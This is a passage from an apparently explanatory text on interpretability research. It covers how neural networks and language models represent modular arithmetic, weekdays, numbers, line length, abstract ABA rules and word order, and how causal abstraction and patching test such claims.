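Other networks use the same circles differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer network on addition with a modulus of 59. One had ordinary attention, which makes it easy to multiply quantities that come from the two inputs, as the identities require. It learned the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The other had fixed attention and learned an algorithm that they call the pizza, which works as follows:

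1. Place *a* and *b* on a circle, as before.
2. Take the point halfway between them.
3. Find which line through the centre of the circle this point is closest to. Each possible answer has its own line.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 7 is at 225 degrees and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on the same line through the center, and both pairs add up to 3. The points closest to any one line form two opposite slices of the circle, which give the pizza algorithm its name. The pizza algorithm uses absolute values instead of multiplication, and ordinary neurons compute them easily.

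The pizza method works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish the sums 8 and 10. The method multiplies each answer's score by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which shrinks towards 0 as the numbers approach opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the networks apart. In the second network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*, and the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. When they kept only one of its circles, the network answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly and failed completely at certain values of *a* − *b*. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

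Some networks used neither algorithm and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Correct answers are therefore poor evidence that a network represents numbers as a circle, and finding a circle does not show how the network adds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits are all versions of one more abstract algorithm. The clock and pizza algorithms can both be versions of it and still differ in their details. Those details matter for predicting mistakes, since only the pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

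### Weekdays and months in language models

Ordinary language models also contain circles, though nobody trained them to do clock arithmetic. Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for these circles with sparse autoencoders in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They grouped dictionary features that point in similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the seven days lay in a circle in calendar order when reconstructed from one group, and other groups gave circles for months and for years of the twentieth century.

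A circle in a plot could still represent two separate concepts, one on each axis. Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A representation of latitude and longitude might be reducible because the two could be independent. On a circle, the horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates depend on each other. Out of 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility.

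To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a probe to turn the activations at the day's name into a point on a circle, with day number *α* at

(cos(2π*α*/7), sin(2π*α*/7))

The researchers then moved the point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The averaged part carried no information about the day, so the later layers must have read it from the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, about as many as by guessing, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

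### Integers on a helix

Whole numbers do not repeat, but their last digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the language model GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied Fourier analysis to the activations. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the activations also moved roughly along a straight line as the number grew. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and they fitted a version with four circles that share one line:

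*h*(*a*) = *C* [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …] for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here *C* is a matrix of fitted weights that turns the nine numbers in brackets into an activation vector. The number 37, for example, is at 252 degrees on the circle of period 10, the same position as 7 and 97, and at about 133 degrees on the circle of period 100.

They tested the fit on sums. In a sum such as 12 + 5, they replaced the activation vector for 12 with the helix's vector for another number, such as 37, and measured how much the score for 42 rose. The average rise was 7.21 in the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real vector for the other number. A polynomial with as many terms reached only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. So the model uses something very like the helix to add. On multiplication by 1.5, whole-number division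 by 5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the same number of directions chosen only for how much the activations vary along them, so the model probably uses more than the helix for other tasks.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as numbers and then converts the sum to a month, rather than turning its 12-point circle as these findings suggested. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

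The circle of months was present at the word "August". At the end of the prompt, it was absent in layer 18, where the model combined the two inputs, and became detectable only in layers 22 to 25. The researchers also took the part of the activations that carries the result in month questions and copied it into ordinary addition prompts. In more than 60 per cent of cases the model output the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March.

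The model computes the sum itself on circles, with periods suited to decimal numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19 on the circle of period 5, so the model needs a larger circle, such as one of period 20, to distinguish 14 from them. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP left it at 86 per cent.

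This qualifies the earlier weekday result but doesn't contradict it. Engels and colleagues changed the model's representation of the day at the word that names it, where both studies found a circle. Their intervention shows that later layers read the day from the circle, but those layers could then convert it to an ordinary number.

A calendar program would also store August as 8, add 6 and take the remainder after dividing by 12. Its remainder rule is separate and works for any sum and any modulus. Llama 3.1 8B got 82 per cent of month questions right for steps of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. It could not do arithmetic modulo 12 when asked in plain numbers. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying its activations into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. This suggests that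 it often computed the right sum but failed to convert it into the right month.

### Line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Curves also appear in tasks other than arithmetic. When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line ends from a list of words and word fragments, without seeing the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

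The researchers first noticed dictionary features that were active only at certain points in a line, such as between 35 and 55 characters from its start. Ten such features covered the whole range. They then averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. Such a curve is a manifold, a shape on which each position represents a value of the concept. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a two-dimensional case in which the positions of stars and constellations lie on a sphere.

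In one test, the line limit was 50 characters, the text had used 42, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the true character count and added those for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve. Deleting those dimensions harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other text.

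A linear probe could also predict the count from an early layer, explaining 98.5 per cent of its variation. This result alone does not show that the model stores the count along a line. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a line would work badly. One is that, with 150 steps along a single direction, either the vectors would have to be very long or the steps would be too small to stand out from noise.

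The other is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention heads compare two vectors by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If each quantity were a single number, multiplying a count of 45 by a width of 50 would give 2,250, and multiplying it by a width of 80 would give 3,600, so the result would be larger for the line with more room left. With curves, a head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the result peaks when the line is almost full. The researchers found heads that do this. One of them could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different rotations could together.

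### What lies between the points

When a researcher draws a smooth curve through seven averages, one for each day of the week, only those seven points come from data. The stretches between them might represent something, such as late Monday evening, or they might just be artifacts of drawing the curve.

Some evidence favoured the first view. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activations slightly towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations from one day to another along a fitted curve. The model's output probabilities stayed close to ones it produces naturally, but ended up far from them when the activations were moved in a straight line.

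Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, directly tested the stretches between weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the layer 2 activations around the weekday ring at a steady speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so the model behaved as if it had seven separate states. The change was much smoother when they intervened in layer 28, close to the output, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. Few layers remain after layer 28 that could turn an in-between position into one day or the other.

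They also looked for inputs that would put the activations between two days on the ring. Mentioning a time of day rotated the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the difference between late and early times, a direction outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" mostly moved the activations inwards from one of the two days rather than around the ring towards the other.

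Days may be a special case because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a better test of continuity. Part of the step pattern comes from the seven day names in the model's vocabulary, though a weaker pattern remained without them. Any proposed manifold should still have to pass their tests. Natural inputs should reach the positions between known points, and moving activations there early in the network should produce behaviour that fits an in-between value.

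Even when number vectors lie on a real curve, a network may use one part of each vector to compare numbers and another to determine which number to output. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) describes a small network trained to read a list of numbers and output the largest so far. Its number vectors lay on a curve stretched along one direction. Giving a number a larger number's position along that direction made the network treat it as larger in comparisons at 40 per cent of the relevant places, but the network almost never output the larger number. Swapping everything except that direction made the network output the larger number at 92 per cent of places, but hardly changed comparisons. A probe read the numbers from the vectors very accurately, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the one used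 for comparison. Because this was a minimal network, the result shows that this separation is possible but not how common it is.

### Curves in pieces

A single direction cannot hold a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees, the days' positions along the horizontal axis are:

| Days | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

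Someone who read only this direction would confuse Tuesday with Sunday. A sparse autoencoder can use more directions, but, as in the toy case with three concepts, its penalty is lower with one feature for each day (a total strength of 1) than with four features for the ends of the two axes (1.27 on average). Training therefore tends to produce one feature for Tuesday and another for Wednesday, and neither shows that the two days belong to the same circle.

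Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this fragmentation in five types of autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing a curve well took many more features than the curve has dimensions, and the features partly duplicated one another. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so fired once a decade, while others carried information about the decade. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found features in Google's Gemma models that neatly divided up the depth of nested brackets, but features for the size of a number responded erratically.

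Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why two training runs produce different dictionaries, since each run can divide the same curve in different places. That is plausible for numbers and dates, but they did not measure how many of the mismatched features belong to curves, so it may explain only a small part of the difference between dictionaries.

Defenders of linear features can reply that a curve made of many pieces is still made of linear features. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane. The ten features for line length closely reconstruct the curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, likewise found that a set of linear probes placed along a curve represented it very well. These results support the claim that linear tools can recover the information, but not the stronger claim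 that each concept has its own direction.

The better description depends on what the network does with the concept. If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven features describe the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B better than a ring does, because the model makes little use of the space between the days. For line length, the curve lets us describe what the attention heads do as a single rotation, whereas a list of features splits that rotation into many separate connections. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax".

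To find a curve, a researcher usually has to know the quantity in advance so that they can average the activations at each value. Bhalla and colleagues tried to avoid this by grouping features according to how often they fire together or exclude each other. Their method recovered the curves for temperature and colour, and also found one they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text. They describe the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once can blur the groups.

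## Abstract rules such as ABA in language models

The concepts in the earlier cases describe particular things, such as a square, a sentence or a day of the week, whereas a rule such as "repeat the first word" applies to any words. To follow the rule with combinations of words it has never encountered, a model needs some way to represent "the first word, whatever it is", which in a program would be a variable.

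Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested language models on two such rules. Each prompt has two complete examples and a third line that the model must finish:

| | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac ^ ilege ^ iac | iac ^ ilege ^ ilege |
| Example 2 | ptest ^ yi ^ ptest | ptest ^ yi ^ yi |
| Unfinished line | ks ^ ixe ^ | ks ^ ixe ^ |
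| Right answer | ks | ixe |

The "words" are fragments picked at random from the model's vocabulary, and no two lines share any of them. Word associations don't help, because ordinary text gives no reason to expect "ks" after "ixe", and the examples contain neither. The lines have only their pattern of repetition in common. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues used rules of this kind to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract patterns. Llama-3.1 70B completed 95 per cent of the prompts correctly after two examples.

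### Three groups of attention heads

An attention head copies information from one position in a text to another. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position so far, then adds up those positions' value vectors, giving the most weight to the best matches.

Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that together complete the pattern. On the ABA prompt they work as follows:

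1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the last word of each example. At the second "iac", they attend to the first "iac" because the two match. What they copy back is mostly that word's position in the line and not the word. The result amounts to "same as the first item", which serves as the variable A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. They attend to the last word of each example and copy the variable they find there, again A.
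3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use A to find the matching item in the unfinished line, and copy the word itself, "ks".

The retrieval heads use the variable A as a pointer to the place where the word is stored. This works only if the model has already marked "ks" as the A of its line. Yang and colleagues assume it has, based on earlier work on how models tag words.

A comparison of value vectors across prompts tested what the heads copy. If the vectors represent variables, different words that play the same role should have similar vectors. The abstraction heads' vectors had a correlation of 0.67 with this pattern and 0.17 with the pattern expected if they represented words. For retrieval heads, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.55. Further tests with four-item patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, suggested that the induction heads choose where to attend mainly by position in the line,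 so they "predict the next variable" by looking up what filled the same slot in earlier examples.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Most of the evidence for these groups comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and measure the change in the output. Marks and Tegmark used it with Toronto and Chicago to find where a model represents truth. For abstraction heads, Yang and colleagues used pairs like this one:

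| | Prompt 1 (ABA) | Prompt 2 (ABB) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac, ilege, iac | ilege, iac, iac |
| Example 2 | ptest, yi, ptest | yi, ptest, ptest |
| Unfinished line | ks, ixe | ixe, ks |
| Right answer | ks | ks |

The examples end in the same words in both prompts, and the right answer is the same. Only the roles differ, because "iac" is an A in prompt 1 and a B in prompt 2. The test of one head has four steps:

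1. Run the model on prompt 2 and save the head's output at the last word of each example.
2. Run the model on prompt 1 and record its scores for "ks" and "ixe".
3. Run prompt 1 again, replacing the head's output at those two words with the saved output, and record the scores again.
4. Calculate how far the replacement moved the scores towards "ixe".

If the head's output encodes the variable, the examples are now marked as ABB, so the model's answer to "ks, ixe" should move towards "ixe". The answer should stay the same if the output encodes the word, because the words at those positions are identical in both prompts.

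The measure in step 4 is

*s* = (ixe − ks, after patching) − (ixe − ks, before patching)

Suppose that "ks" scores 9 and "ixe" scores 5 before patching, and 8 and 6 afterwards. Then *s* = (6 − 8) − (5 − 9) = 2. The model still answers "ks", so a head can have a clearly positive score even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

The other two groups need slightly different tests, and for retrieval heads the prediction is the reverse:

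| Heads | Where to patch | Second prompt | If the output carries the variable | If it carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | last word of each example | same words, roles swapped | towards "ixe" | no change |
| Induction | end of the prompt | same words, roles swapped | towards "ixe" | no change |
| Retrieval | end of the prompt | same rule, unfinished line reversed | no change | towards "ixe" |

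With 5,120 heads to test, some would score well by luck. Yang and colleagues therefore set a threshold that gave less than a 5 per cent chance of even one false positive. Few heads passed, and the three groups were largely separate.

In this task, the last word of an example is an A exactly when the rule is ABA, so patching cannot show whether the model represents "this word is an A" or "this example follows the ABA rule". Longer patterns, in which the same variable appears under several rules, could separate the two.

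### Removing the heads

Patching shows that these heads can change the answer, but not whether the model needs them. To test this, Yang and colleagues switched off the heads in each group cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. The model therefore needs these heads for the task, though it may also need them for many other tasks.

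The study covered 13 models. Given ten examples, all nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were nearly perfect, and all nine had the three groups. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and smaller, did poorly and had very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

In Llama-3.1 70B, the same three stages appeared in puzzles with letters ("i j k" becomes "i j l") and with pairs of words ("rich" and "poor"), but the model did not always use the same heads. Among the induction heads, scores for antonym and synonym problems correlated at −0.63. Llama seems to reuse the overall procedure with partly different components, whereas a program would normally handle its variables the same way for both relations.

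### A task in one vector

Two years earlier, Todd, Li and colleagues had found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that a single vector can encode a whole task. To find the vector for "give the antonym", they ran a model on lists of antonym pairs and averaged each attention head's output at the end of the prompt. They then shuffled the answers in the lists so that the pairs were no longer related, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. The function vector is the sum of the averages from the most effective heads (ten in GPT-J).

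Adding the vector to a middle layer makes the model do the task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt "good:" then produces "bad". Across six tasks, Todd and colleagues raised accuracy without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B. They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the antonym 67.7 per cent of the time with the vector and 0.3 per cent without it.

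A function vector triggers a computation in later layers, which explains why it has little effect when added near the output. It is not a fixed offset between word vectors, like the one from "king" to "queen". A fixed offset could not produce antonyms, because the same offset would have to lead from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" back to "hot".

Function vectors can carry a rule from one prompt to another. Heads that score higher as symbolic induction heads also tend to contribute more to these vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 in Yang and colleagues' study. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, injected function vectors into prompts without examples and raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent. The vector largely replaced the induction stage but still depended on intact retrieval heads, which is good independent support for the order of the stages.

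*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests that models might have a kind of systematicity if a single vector could perform its task on any input. GPT-J, at 57.5 per cent, falls well short of that, while Llama 2 70B comes closer.

### Right answers without the variable

A network can also pass this kind of test without representing a variable. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB. They computed the average activations for A and for B at the last word of the example, then replaced one average with the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this replacement changed the answer to the one the opposite rule would give.

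| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more words, 2 rules | close to 100% |

The network with 100 words and two rules still answered new prompts correctly. With much more training, its flip rate rose sharply, as in the networks that learned modular addition. In another experiment, each word appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. Accuracy on similar prompts was nearly perfect, but the flip rate was close to zero. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with the small vocabulary failed.

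The networks with high flip rates had abstraction heads like Llama's, but no induction or retrieval heads. They stored the two words of the unfinished line in separate parts of the activation space. For one of the rules, later layers rotated these parts so that the correct word was in the part used for the output. Even plain networks without attention had high flip rates when the training data were varied enough. As with the clock and the pizza, we can't tell which algorithm a network uses just from the task and its answers.

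### When any network fits any algorithm

Researchers therefore need a standard for when a network carries out one algorithm and not another. A common one is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain with a small circuit. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1:

*B*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0

*B*₂ = 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, otherwise 0

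*C* = 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise 0

They also describe a neural network for the same task. Two of its units compute *A*₁ − *A*₂ and *A*₂ − *A*₁, with negative results set to 0. Their outputs are equal exactly when the inputs match, so checking whether the outputs are equal gives *B*₁.

The match must also survive interventions. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 0, so *C* is 0. Giving *B*₂ the value it would have for 1, 1, 0, 0 changes *C* to 1. Copying the corresponding units between two runs of the network must change its output in the same way. In general,

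*τ*(run(*N*, *i*)) = run(*A*, *ω*(*i*))

where *i* is an intervention on the network *N*, *ω* translates it into an intervention on the algorithm *A*, and *τ* translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables.

In a large network, a variable rarely has its own units, so researchers train an alignment map. This reversible function transforms the activations so that a few of the new numbers hold the variable. Researchers then swap those numbers between runs and count how often the output is what the algorithm predicts.

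Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this standard cannot show which algorithm a network uses if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The activations therefore identify the input, so a complex enough map can compute the variable from them and then select activations that produce the required answer. The algorithm is then in the map, which was also the concern with using a non-linear probe to find the Othello board.

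Their experiments went beyond the theorem, using the task of finishing sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one variable for the order of the names, ABAB or ABBA. With a complex map, the algorithm fitted language models with random weights 100 per cent of the time, although such models cannot do the task.

### Limits on the map and on the claims

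One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance during training, while a complex map fitted almost perfectly from the start. But this remedy assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, which is often what researchers are trying to find out. They could instead report how accuracy rises with the map's complexity, as with probes, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

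Testing on new material seems the most useful remedy. A complex map tested by Sutter and colleagues failed on names it had not seen in training. Geiger and colleagues also recommend judging such mappings by generalisation and prediction. The ABA study does well by this standard. A linear probe trained on the outputs of the abstraction or induction heads could distinguish ABA from ABB with over 98 per cent accuracy on entirely different words. The outputs also contained some information about the particular words, which bears on whether the variables should be called symbols. The patching experiments copied whole head outputs without a trained map, so no map could have supplied the algorithm.

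*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with an imaginary model that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose one unit records the subject's gender, −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. Another unit controls the verb, −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). A linear map could take the direction halfway between the two units as its variable. Copying the position along that direction from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds 2 to both units. The result is (0, 1), so the model writes "are", as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number. The mistake is visible here because the model writes "the woman is" when nothing has been changed. A false algorithm that also predicted the right outputs would be much harder to catch. The researchers found such parasite features in real language models,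 in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should match each claim to its evidence. A successful probe supports only a claim about association. Patching supports a claim about an intervention's effect on the prompts tested, but it does not establish that the heads are the only mechanism or that the effect extends to other kinds of prompt. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt needs even stronger evidence.

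On prompts that Llama-3.1 70B got wrong, its induction heads' outputs correlated less strongly with the pattern expected of variables (0.49) than on prompts it got right (0.63). A poorly represented variable may have caused the mistakes, but these figures show only an association. Testing this explanation would require patching a clearer version of the variable into the model on the prompts it failed and checking whether its answers became right.

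## Word order and sentence roles in language models

In the ABA puzzles, a model had to keep track of which word was A and which was B. It has to do the same for sentences, which have more positions. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words but mean different things. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector for each word, as the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis suggests, both sentences would get the same vector, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Cognitive scientists call the problem of representing which word fills which role the binding problem. It also arises in arithmetic (4 − 7 is not 7 − 4), logic and computer code.

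If a network had a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, it would need a million vectors for 50,000 words in 20 positions, and what it learned about "cats" as a subject wouldn't help it with "cats" as an object. A program avoids this by storing the word in a slot named "subject". In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks learn an equivalent of these slots without having them built in.

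### Multiplying fillers by roles

The hypothesis uses a scheme that one of its proposers, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, set out in full in 1990. The scheme treats a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. Each filler has a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*. The tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* multiplies each entry of *f* by each entry of *r* and arranges the results in a grid. For example, (2, 5) ⊗ (1, 3) is a grid with the rows (2, 6) and (5, 15).

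Adding the grids for all the pairs gives a tensor product representation of the structure. McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general version:

*h* = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *h* is the activation vector that the formula predicts. The weights *W* turn the grid into a vector of the right length and can stretch or rotate the space, and *b* shifts the result.

Take pairs of letters, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. Let the role "first" be (1, 0) and the role "second" be (0, 1), and suppose that *W* and *b* change nothing. The pair CA is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = [3, 1], while AC is [1, 3]. Other role vectors give other codes:

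| First | Second | CA | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | [3, 1] | [1, 3] |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | [4, 2] | [4, −2] |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | [4, 4] | [4, 4] |

In the second row, each number combines both letters, but the letters can still be recovered. Half the sum of the two numbers gives the first letter, and half the difference gives the second. For CA, these are 3 and 1. Recovering a filler in this way is called unbinding. A linear probe can do it because it needs only a weighted sum, and the recovery is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In the third row, both positions have the same role vector, so the binding problem returns.

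Lee and colleagues' Othello board probe has the same form, with squares as roles and their states as fillers. They decoded the structure from the activations, whereas McCoy and Smolensky's group started with the structure and tried to construct the activations from it.

### Replacing a network's activations with a formula

The method is called DISCOVER, and it has four steps:

1. Choose the fillers and guess the roles that the network might use.
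2. Run the network on many inputs and record its activation vectors. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's output is as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
3. On new inputs, put the formula's output in place of the network's own activations and let the rest of the network run as usual.
4. Count how often the network still gives exactly the right answer.

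This is a harder test than a probe, because the formula has to reproduce everything in the vector that the rest of the network uses, while a probe only has to read one piece of information from it.

McCoy and colleagues first tried it on small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. They trained ten copies to reverse lists of up to six letters, such as turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of each network, the encoder, compresses the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and the other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten copies reversed every list in the test set correctly, so the vector had to contain both the letters and their order. The researchers compared five sets of roles, or role schemes. For the list Q M Z C, the schemes assign these roles:

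| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from end | 2nd and 3rd from end | 3rd and 2nd from end | 4th and last |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

The bag-of-words scheme, which is the hypothesis that the vector has no structure, did very badly, as one would expect. With bidirectional roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly.

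Left-to-right roles specify a list completely, so their failure reveals something about how the network represents order, beyond the fact that it does. Z is third from the left in both Q M Z and Q M Z C, so a left-to-right formula has to add the same vector for Z in both. A network that counts from the end would treat Z as last in the first list and second from last in the second, and no choice of *W* could correct for that difference.

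The bidirectional scheme has 21 roles and did better than the neighbours scheme, which has 729, so its advantage didn't come from having more numbers to adjust. The same held when McCoy and colleagues tried three tasks on four kinds of network, including transformers. Bidirectional roles averaged above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3 per cent in the other. Left-to-right roles generally suited networks that copied lists, and right-to-left roles suited those that reversed them. When the task was to put letters in alphabetical order, for which the original order doesn't matter, even the bag-of-words scheme worked fairly well.

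Networks can also mark position by magnitude. Suppose A is 1 and C is 3, and the role "first" is 10 and "second" is 1. Then CA becomes 31 and AC becomes 13, and both letters lie along a single line. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) found something comparable in the smallest networks it trained to repeat a list. It calls these codes onions, because the positions form layers of different magnitude and any direction cuts across several layers. Larger networks kept each position in its own set of directions. A tensor product formula can still work when a linear probe fails. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, linear probes could not fully read some positions in two kinds of recurrent network, but the decoders worked almost perfectly on the formula's output.

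### What a full stop records

An early version of DISCOVER had much less success with sentences than with lists. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) applied it to four networks that turned a sentence into a single vector. On three of four tasks, a bag of words approximated these vectors about as well as any scheme that included word positions. On the fourth, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, including positions improved the approximation for some of the networks. The researchers suggested that the networks stored a bag of words plus incomplete information about structure.

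Modern language models produce one vector per layer for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), rather than a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked at the full stop, the first token at which a model that processes text from left to right has the whole sentence available. They studied seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. Marks and Tegmark also took their truth directions from the full stop.

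To check that the full stop's activations record the sentence, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from them. The decoder was always right for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." It usually reproduced more than 85 per cent of word lists and more than 50 per cent of complex sentences without error. They then gave the same decoder the formula's output instead of the activations.

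For simple sentences, roles for subject, verb and object gave perfect results. Word position could also explain this, because the subject was always the second word and the object always the last. Complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", separate grammar from position, and on these bidirectional roles did much better than grammatical ones. They remained ahead even with new decoders trained to write out the sentence's grammatical structure. The representation at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order.

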